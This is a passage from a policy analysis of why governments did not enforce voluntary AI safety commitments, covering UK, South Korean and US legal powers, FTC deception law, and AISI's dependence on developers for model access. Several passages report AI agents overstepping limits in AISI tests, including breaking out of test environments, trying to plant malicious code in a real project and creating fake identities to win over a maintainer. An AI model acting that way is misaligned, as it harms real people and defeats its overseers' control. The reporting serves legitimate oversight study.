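| IBM | May 2024 | A summary of its existing AI governance practices |
| Samsung | May 2024 | A framework for AI that runs on devices |
| 01.AI, MiniMax | By February 2025 | No framework |

Just before the deadline, the UK government updated its list of signatories, but only to add new ones. On 19 February the Midas Project, rather than the government, named companies that had fallen short. In its press release, it called on governments and civil society to make sure that companies did not benefit from the reputation such promises brought them without following through.

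Clark could have named the companies that had missed the deadline when answering a third written question, five months after it, about what the government was doing to ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeats the earlier text without the paragraph about Google. Clark named no company and did not mention that several had no framework. Clark did refer to AISI's talks with "all major developers" about implementing their frameworks, but such talks would be of little use with a company that had not written one. Mistral and Zhipu may not have counted as major developers, and AISI may have had no talks with them.

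Diplomacy might partly explain this answer, though unclear wording cannot. None of the eight was based in Britain, and three were based in China. Mistral is French, so naming the absentees in Paris would have embarrassed the summit's host over its best-known AI developer. Britain could still have marked on its own web page which signatories had published a framework.

### South Korea

South Korea was in a different position because two of the signatories, Naver and Samsung, were South Korean companies. METR counts Naver's framework among those for severe risks but lists Samsung's document, which deals with AI on devices, separately. The South Korean government therefore had an obvious reason to ask Samsung, one of the country's largest companies, whether its document met the commitment.

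Three Korean-language web searches found no public statement by the South Korean government on any signatory's compliance. The searches covered the science ministry and company compliance, Gemini 2.5 and the British letter, and follow-up by South Korea's AI Safety Institute. They did not extend to the ministry's own websites or to newspaper archives, so they could have missed a statement.

At the summit, South Korea also obtained the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a separate promise from 14 companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development* covered the pledge at the time. The searches found no official account of what became of the safety commitments, and they cannot show whether officials privately raised Samsung's framework with the company.

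## Legal powers that were missing, unused or withdrawn

A lack of legal power may also explain why Britain and South Korea let shortfalls pass. The British government can largely do no more than ask companies to keep their commitments, and the same was largely true of the South Korean government until January 2026. The United States has stronger options, since a consumer protection agency there has long acted on broken public promises and federal departments buy AI from several of the companies that signed the commitments.

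### Britain's testers can only ask

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Cabinet Office, and no Act of Parliament gives it powers over developers. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, can demand information from a company and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking the law. AISI can only ask a developer for a model, and the developer may refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that changing this would take legislation. When the White House asked American developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, the institute's access was interrupted for 17 days, and it had no legal right to insist on access.

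In the AI Safety Institute's founding paper, the UK government wrote that nobody outside the companies could verify the results of their own tests, and it expected the institute's evidence to inform later regulation. MPs asked about that regulation at least twice in 2025. Parallel Parliament records a question of 25 March about giving the institute regulatory powers, including over safety testing and enforcement. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government had a clear ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems, but Parliament has passed no such law.

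In July, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered another question, this one directly about whether AISI would get statutory powers. The answer did not mention the institute and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". The medicines regulator, for example, deals with AI in medical devices. This approach suits many products, but a general-purpose model's safety report is not tied to any one use, so no regulator has an obvious reason to ask for it when it is missing.

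*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the missing powers in more detail. It lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, several of which correspond closely to what companies had promised voluntarily.

One missing power in Britain is a statutory power to obtain models. The committee found that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Google told TIME that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did, but without such a power, this late access was not unlawful in Britain.

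The committee also found no mandatory system for reporting incidents, although the White House commitments include a promise to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments. A developer whose model breaks into an outside system during a test can therefore largely decide when to tell British officials.

The committee also found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. This matters most when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety, because the developer can release it anyway. In the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, but no British official could enforce that promise, even if AISI's tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold.

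The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling those models in Britain, but even with new powers it would struggle to control how companies train and test them abroad. The committee therefore recommends combining domestic legislation, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, with an international convention.

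The government has moved more slowly. After a summer in which AI agents broke out of test environments, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, announced £115 million for programmes on biosecurity and incident response and pointed to a bill on the cyber security of critical services, but offered AISI no new powers. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks. He presented these as principles to start a conversation before Britain's presidency of the G20 (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

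General consumer law offered one narrow route to enforcement. Until April 2025, British regulations on unfair trading could treat a company's failure to keep a commitment in a code of conduct as misleading, provided the commitment was firm and verifiable and the company had told customers it was bound by the code. The deadline for safety frameworks was firm and verifiable, but an enforcer would also have had to show that the Seoul text was legally a code of conduct and that breaking it was likely to change what an average consumer bought. A case against Mistral or Zhipu over a document that few consumers had heard of would probably have failed.

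So Britain could hardly have fined anyone, but its lack of powers explains much less about why ministers were so quiet. In May 2024, days after the Seoul summit, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee proposed a sanction that required no statute. Its chair, Greg Clark, wanted the next government to name publicly every developer that withheld a model from pre-release testing, according to Wired-Gov. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the committee also wanted to know which models the institute had been unable to test and why. The committee treated legislation as a further step, in case regulators turned out to lack powers. Ministers could have adopted the proposal at any time, including when they gave written answers about Google in 2025.

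### Deception law in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A company can violate it by breaking a voluntary promise. In 2011, for example, the FTC accused Google of violating the principles of Safe Harbor, and Google settled. Safe Harbor was a voluntary arrangement between the United States and the European Union under which companies publicly certified that they protected personal data in certain ways. A company that claimed to follow the principles had to do so. The White House could have used the same design in 2023 by having each signatory of its AI commitments tell customers that it followed them.

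In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out what it must show. The right-hand column applies each element to a company that promised a safety report for every major model and then released a major model without one.

| Element of deception | Applied to the missing report |
|---|---|
| A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers | Customers would have to expect a report because of the promise |
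| Consumers are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances | They would have to reasonably read the promise as covering this model, with a report due by its release |
| The claim is material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do | The existence of a report would have to matter to their choice of product |

Materiality is probably the hardest of these to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, but a company can rebut this with evidence. A business that builds a product on someone else's model may well read the model card before choosing, but most people who open a free chatbot probably do not, and a company could commission a survey to show this.

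A related problem is that companies made the promises to the White House and the summit hosts, and many customers never saw them. Unlike someone suing for fraud, who usually has to prove reliance on a claim, the FTC does not have to prove that any particular customer relied on it, but the claim must be likely to mislead customers of some kind. The FTC's case would be stronger if a company had repeated the promise to the public, as OpenAI did in its progress report before the Paris summit and Anthropic does on its web page about its commitments.

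Vague wording could help either the FTC or the developer. Under the 1983 statement, a company is liable if reasonable consumers could understand its claim in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, so a developer could not defend itself simply by reading "significant" releases narrowly. But the FTC would have to show that consumers did reasonably read the promise more broadly. Loose assurances, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, also do not generally count in law as claims that can be false. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have made a poor case too, because the White House text sets no deadline.

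A missed Seoul deadline would have been easier to prove, but the companies that most clearly missed it were unpromising targets for the FTC. Of the six signatories that had published no framework by December 2025, only Inflection was American, and it had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The FTC might also have struggled to find many consumers who had chosen Inflection because of its Seoul commitments.

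In a first deception case, the FTC normally obtains an order telling the company to stop rather than a fine. A company that violates the order can then face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. A first order against an AI developer could have made a voluntary promise binding, with fines for breaking it.

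The FTC could also find out what companies had done without first building a case. In July 2023, the month of the first White House commitments, news emerged that it had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. The demand covered OpenAI's public statements about what its products could do and its disclosures about their limitations and risks, according to *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. That November the agency approved a resolution that made it easier for its staff to issue such demands in AI investigations, according to the New Hampshire Banking Department's *FTC authorizes compulsory process for AI-related products and services*.

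Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3-0 to send such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, about chatbots that act as companions. The questions covered the effects on children and how companies enforced their own rules. The agency could have used the same procedure to ask every American signatory which commitments it had kept and what evidence it had. The FTC would not have needed to prove that the promises were material or that anyone had relied on them.

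In 2023 and 2024, the White House could not have ordered the FTC to investigate a shortfall, because the agency was then independent and chose its own investigations. Officials could still have publicly referred a shortfall to it.

### The FTC investigation of 2026

The FTC began examining the safety of AI companies in 2026, and on 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) cites a New York Post report that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was preparing demands that would compel executives to hand over documents and testify about the safety of their models. By mid-October the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026). CBS News reported that month that the FTC wanted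 documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

The FTC's investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). When the investigation was announced, neither ABC nor CBS described the specific conduct that the FTC was examining. Officials may be comparing the companies' public promises with their conduct, as they normally would in a deception case, but there is no public evidence that those promises include the White House or Seoul commitments.

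The FTC may not need a safety promise to act against a company. An act can be unfair without being deceptive if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. A company whose agents damage someone else's computer systems might meet that test. Investigators would also have more concrete harm to point to if they started from the summer's incidents rather than from a model card published late.

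Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that news of the FTC's investigation came a day after leading AI companies signed a new pledge at the White House to police themselves. Walker says the new rules are similar to what the companies were already doing. The investigation had begun earlier, in the summer, so the timing does not show that the FTC intends to enforce the pledge.

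The FTC's investigation shows that the agency believes it can question developers about safety under laws that already existed when Biden obtained the commitments. The investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the FTC could end it without charging anyone.

### The reporting duty that lasted until January 2025

Biden also created a legal duty that overlapped with the commitments. His executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models to submit reports. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies.

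The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters, including those with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take nearly 12 days to reach the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of that threshold. The order therefore applied mostly to models that companies were still planning or training.

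Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests. These reports would have gone to the government and not the public, so they would not have replaced a model card, but they covered promises that outsiders could hardly check. Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence about the protection of model weights, and the government could ask the companies about this directly. A person who wilfully refused to provide information under the act risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

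The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from AI developers. That September, the department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. It never finalized the regulation, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The duty ended three weeks before the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks and two months before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trump revoked the order but not the underlying act, so his administration could have kept or replaced the duty. The public record does not show whether every company reported as required before then, or how officials responded to any that did not. Even while in force, the order gave the government no power to punish a breach of the commitments themselves, such as a failure to publish a report.

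### Conditions in government contracts

A government that buys AI can write its requirements into the contract. For example, it could require a supplier to publish a model card before officials start using a model, and keep the right to end the contract if the supplier does not. This avoids the problems of deception law, because the government is the customer and can decide what is material to it. It also usually requires no new statute.

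The Biden administration made limited use of its purchasing power. In September 2024, its budget office issued guidance that encouraged agencies buying AI to get information from suppliers about testing and risks, but it did not make compliance with the White House commitments a general condition of sale.

Federal spending on frontier models grew under Trump, but the government still did not make it conditional on compliance with the earlier promises. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The announcement came less than a week after xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, so the US government had not brokered its promises. It was, however, xAI's home government and was about to become a large customer.

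The administration was willing to impose such conditions for other purposes. Later that month Trump ordered agencies to include "ideological neutrality" terms in their contracts for language models and to make suppliers that broke them pay for removing the model. An equivalent clause on safety reports would have been no harder to write, and easier to check. In February 2026 the administration went further and told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but it did so because of the company's limits on military use of its models, not because of a missed safety commitment.

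Federal procurement rules allow agencies to bar a company from contracts to protect the government, but not to punish the company, so an official could not have excluded Google from all federal business as a penalty for a late model card. Agencies could only have set a relevant requirement for future purchases and applied it to every bidder. That might have worked well with companies that wanted government business, but it would have done little about a signatory such as Zhipu, which had no such business to lose.

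### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea had no general AI law when it co-hosted the summit in May 2024. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act that December, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Like other countries, South Korea already had a law against misleading advertising, but using it against a missed safety commitment would have raised much the same questions about consumers as in the United States.

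The act requires companies to label AI-generated content and to tell users when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, which covers fields such as health care and hiring. Operators of high-impact systems must also manage risks, provide for human oversight and keep records. A foreign company above certain revenue or user thresholds must appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives officials someone to contact.

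The part of the act closest to the Seoul commitments applies to the most powerful systems. The government's implementing decree uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations in training, and adds further criteria. The operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The act does not require companies to publish a safety framework or a model card. A small model that runs on a phone, the kind Samsung's document covers, would be far below the threshold.

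The maximum fine is a modest 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. It applies to a company that fails to give users the required notice, does not appoint a representative, or disobeys a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. A company that neglects its duties for the most powerful systems could therefore be fined only after the ministry had investigated and issued an order, and the company had ignored it.

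The ministry has also announced a grace period of at least a year, so it will not impose fines before late January 2027. Until then, it plans to open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. When the Seoul deadline passed in February 2025, South Korea could have asked Samsung to explain its document, but it did not yet have an AI statute that would have let it demand a better one.

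### Laws that came after the promises

Other governments had also begun to turn parts of the commitments into law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each. The law also forbids these developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, so California's attorney general can act without showing that the statements mattered to consumers. New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

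The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, have until August 2027 to comply.

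These laws would have made some of the earlier shortfalls illegal. If Google released a comparable model in California in 2026 and published its report three weeks later, it could face a penalty. But the laws create new duties from a set date and do not make older promises enforceable. California's attorney general and the European Commission enforce them, and neither brokered the commitments. A company could also argue that such a law had ended its White House commitments, because it had promised to keep them only until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

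| Legal power | Who holds it | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Deception law and study orders | FTC | Before, during and after the commitments |
| Conditions in federal contracts | US agencies | Before, during and after the commitments |
| Reports under the Defense Production Act | US Commerce Department | January 2024 to January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
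| SB 53 | California's attorney general | From January 2026 |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea's science ministry | Duties from January 2026, fines not before January 2027 |
| Power to demand a model or safety report for AISI | Nobody in Britain | Never |

The best-documented shortfalls, the safety frameworks missing in February 2025 and Google's late model card that spring, came just after the American reporting duty ended and before the European, Californian and South Korean laws applied. Missing powers are therefore a good explanation of why Britain and South Korea fined no company, but they do not explain why ministers did not publicly name the companies that fell short.

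The explanation is much weaker for the United States. The FTC had a reason not to bring a case over a late report, because the case might well have failed. That reason does not apply to issuing a study order to ask the American signatories what they had done, or to adding a clause on safety reports to new federal contracts. The US government could have done either in 2025 without a new law, and it used both tools that year for other purposes.

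## Dependence on developers for access to models

Ministers could name a company that had fallen short without any legal power, but they may have worried about how it would respond. British testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer shares it, and a developer that resents public criticism can stop sharing. There is good evidence that British officials thought this way in 2023. The worry explains much less about the United States, and it does not explain why Britain also spared companies that had given its testers no access.

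### What each side gets from testing

AISI needs a developer's cooperation as well as its permission to use a model. It needs the model early enough for its findings to matter, so the company has to tell AISI about a launch that it may be keeping secret from competitors. AISI also tests with some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, and only the developer can arrange that for an unreleased model. When a test gives a strange result, most of the people who can explain it work for the company.

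In return for access, developers get free help from specialists. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares such flaws with the companies, which try to fix them. Developers also get good publicity from the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned AISI's tests in the documents they published with their models o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google pointed to AISI's checks when parliamentarians accused it of breaking its word over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

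An illustration with invented numbers shows how this exchange could keep a government quiet. Suppose a developer will release six major models over the next two years. Officials value a pre-release test of each model at 10 points, so the future tests are worth 60 points. The developer has been publishing its safety reports late. Officials think that criticising it in public would raise the chance of a punctual report from 50% to 80% for each model, and they value a punctual report at 5 points. The expected gain is 6 × 0.3 × 5 = 9 points. Criticism pays only if:

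expected gain in compliance > chance of losing access × value of future tests

If criticizing a developer gains 9 points and losing access to its models loses 60, officials should criticize only when the chance of losing access is below 15%. A 5% chance means an expected loss of 3 points, so they should speak. At 30%, the expected loss is 18 points and they should keep quiet, even though the developer would probably have kept sharing its models if they had spoken.

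Whether criticism is worthwhile depends heavily on how much the government expects the developer to share. If a company shares nothing and probably never will, the expected loss is close to zero, and even a small gain in compliance justifies criticism. A government that reasoned this way would be gentler with developers the more it tested their models. This reasoning leaves out the effect on other developers, who might publish their own reports sooner after watching ministers criticise a competitor, or might become warier of sharing.

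### Britain's promise of early access

Britain's arrangement with the developers predates the Bletchley summit. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to give the government access to new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes.

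The government had negotiated this wording with the companies but had not settled the technical details. Officials did not know whether they would receive the model weights, run the models on secure government computers, or only get a link to a model on a company's servers, where its staff could watch the tests. Read literally, the wording does not guarantee access before release, since a government could have priority over other users on launch day.

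British officials asked for the model weights, which the companies regarded as their most valuable property. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then have asked for the same, and relations became strained. Officials dropped the request when it became clear that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have made it. As a compromise on the risk of snooping, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves.

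TIME reports that officials concluded it was far more important to keep the developers friendly than to antagonise them and risk the access the institute relied on. This is the most direct evidence that dependence shaped British behaviour. It is limited because the article does not name the officials, and because they drew the lesson from a negotiation over what to ask for, not from a company breaking a promise.

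When the UK government launched the institute that November, it announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that leading AI companies had agreed to partner with the institute. In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not provided the promised access. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it.

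Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

That May, the government replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". But the published statement from Bletchley did not promise access, so it is hard to call the missing access a breach. The access fell short of what ministers had announced, and the companies do not appear to have disputed those announcements.

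Access improved later that year. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. TIME identifies these three as Google's Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the last two of which came out after Politico's report. A minister could reasonably have concluded that patience had worked, and the companies may simply have needed time to work out how to run such tests. But they may instead have been responding to the kind of publicity that ministers avoided, since Politico had embarrassed them in the meantime and a committee of MPs had proposed naming every developer that withheld a model.

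### The American testing agreements

The US AI Safety Institute had about a tenth of the budget of the UK AI Safety Institute, but it got its access to models in writing, through memorandums that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Its main advantage was probably that both companies are American.

The Trump administration kept these agreements voluntary and added new ones. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the institute's successor, early access to their models. The new agreements allow for government evaluations before release, further assessments afterwards and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave CAISI versions without the usual safety guardrails, as Geo News'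 *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported.

CAISI relies on developers' goodwill much as AISI does, and its staff have similar reasons to avoid confronting them. Their work also has little to do with late documents. A Reuters factbox carried by teiss describes their focus as "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks on American infrastructure and help with chemical or biological weapons.

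### The release of Mythos 5.1

On 4 August 2026 AISI published findings unfavourable to both Anthropic and OpenAI. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to win over one of its maintainers. AISI found no resulting harm. Its set-up had contributed to the problem because it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

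Four weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to AISI first, although it had given comparable American organisations access. Several outlets described this as a first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), for example, called it the first time that AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. If Politico's 2024 report was right, however, AISI had already missed testing Claude 3 before its release. Withholding Mythos 5.1 was still a clear change of course for Anthropic, which had given AISI the original Mythos model in April.

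There is little evidence that Anthropic left AISI out in retaliation for the August report, though the timing makes it look that way. Anthropic gave no reason for the decision and did not connect it with AISI's findings, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). OpenAI, whose model also appeared in the findings, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same week.

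American policy is a more likely reason. Anthropic said in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access in the US and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either, and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. In July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House denied this.

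People who spoke to the Financial Times said the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI (summarised in Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models. The government's public response was mild. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested Astra, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

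Ministers would have struggled to accuse Anthropic of a breach, because the Seoul text leaves outside testing to the company's judgement. As in 2024, the stronger promise appeared mainly in British ministers' statements.

### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The American official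 said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners.

It is less clear which models the request covered. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that the White House had asked the companies to hold back these three, but neither company confirmed it. The article's subheading described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had "declined" to submit a model. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody had shown that AISI missed these launches, and complying with a government's request is different from refusing on one's own initiative.

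Mythos 5.1 may have been an earlier case of the same policy. The American official told Politico that the United States had applied the policy to "every new frontier model", and Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. AISI's test of Astra seems to contradict the official, unless US agencies had finished with Astra first. Anthropic declined to comment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld Mythos 5.1 at officials' request or by its own decision. Anthropic would have had reason to take even a request seriously, since in June the administration had used export controls to cut off foreign users of the company's newest models.

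On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The actual interruption may have been longer, particularly if it began with Mythos 5.1.

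By the end of October, Anthropic and AISI were working together on the July incident, and they may never have stopped. On 23 October they published separate analyses of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved, each linking to the other's. AISI (2026) called the incident serious and blamed it partly on failures of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably respect the limits it had been given. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations. Both analyses concern Mythos 5, so they do not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

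### How much dependence explains

Dependence on developers for access is a good explanation for Britain's treatment of the companies that AISI tests. When MPs asked about Google in July 2025, the minister described AISI's continuing talks with the company. A government that valued those talks more than an admission that a report was late would probably answer this way. The Cabinet Office replied similarly about Anthropic in September 2026.

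Dependence does not explain why ministers were equally quiet about Mistral and Zhipu, which had published no safety framework. There is no public sign that either company was giving AISI its models before release, so Britain had little access to lose by criticising them. Google and Anthropic had published their frameworks and might have been glad to see competitors held to the same standard, even if ministers feared that criticism of Mistral would unsettle them.

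British officials may also have overestimated the risk of losing access. eWeek reported that in July 2026, less than a year after the parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. OpenAI shared Astra within weeks of AISI's unflattering August report. These cases point to a fairly low chance of losing access, but they are only suggestive, because parliamentarians do not speak for the government and a finding about a model's behaviour is less of an insult than an accusation of bad faith.

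Developers that stopped working with AISI would also lose an outside team that finds flaws before criminals do, and a name they can cite when someone questions their safety work. However, Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition for AISI from other public bodies and American nonprofits, and a developer that can get testing and credibility elsewhere has less reason to tolerate a critical government. On the day Semafor reported the dispute over Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI.

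Dependence is a weaker explanation for the United States. Fourteen of the 16 White House signatories and 11 of the 20 Seoul signatories are headquartered there, and none could easily escape American law by refusing to share a model. Dependence may explain why CAISI's scientists did not complain about missing documents, but it does not explain the silence of the White House or the Federal Trade Commission, since neither needs an early copy of a model to ask a company for a report.

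Even so, the US government bargains with developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of its 2026 testing framework and jointly asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference during development. The White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). This seems to reflect a preference for cooperation more than a fear of losing access, since the same administration had shown in June that it could stop a release.

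Britain wanted these companies to help with public services as well as provide models to test. Meyer (2025) reported in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to help transform public services in February 2025, at about the time it renamed AISI. A dispute over a missing document could have affected such plans as well as AISI's next test.

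### Whether compulsion would work better

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that testers get more through goodwill than they would through a law. A statute can oblige a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to write one that obliges engineers to explain how the model's safeguards work, point out suspected weaknesses, or answer questions at short notice before a launch. In October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described voluntary work with AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* connects this work with the "deep system access" that developers had provided. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says AISI also built trust by recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading developers.

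Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its tests of unreleased models. In a UK government press release, Narayan defended the approach as a way to find and fix flaws before people widely use a system. A legal duty to provide access would also be hard to define. eWeek notes that lawmakers would have to decide whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent equipped with tools, passwords and network access. A company that resented the law could hand over only what the definition required.

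Critics argue that an institute cannot hold a company to account if the company decides whether to be tested. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that a body relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and observed that AISI had more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought that the US government increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI for more than the next two years was "unserious". The Next Web, which collected these reactions, also gave the opposing view that withholding one model might be a single decision and not a policy.

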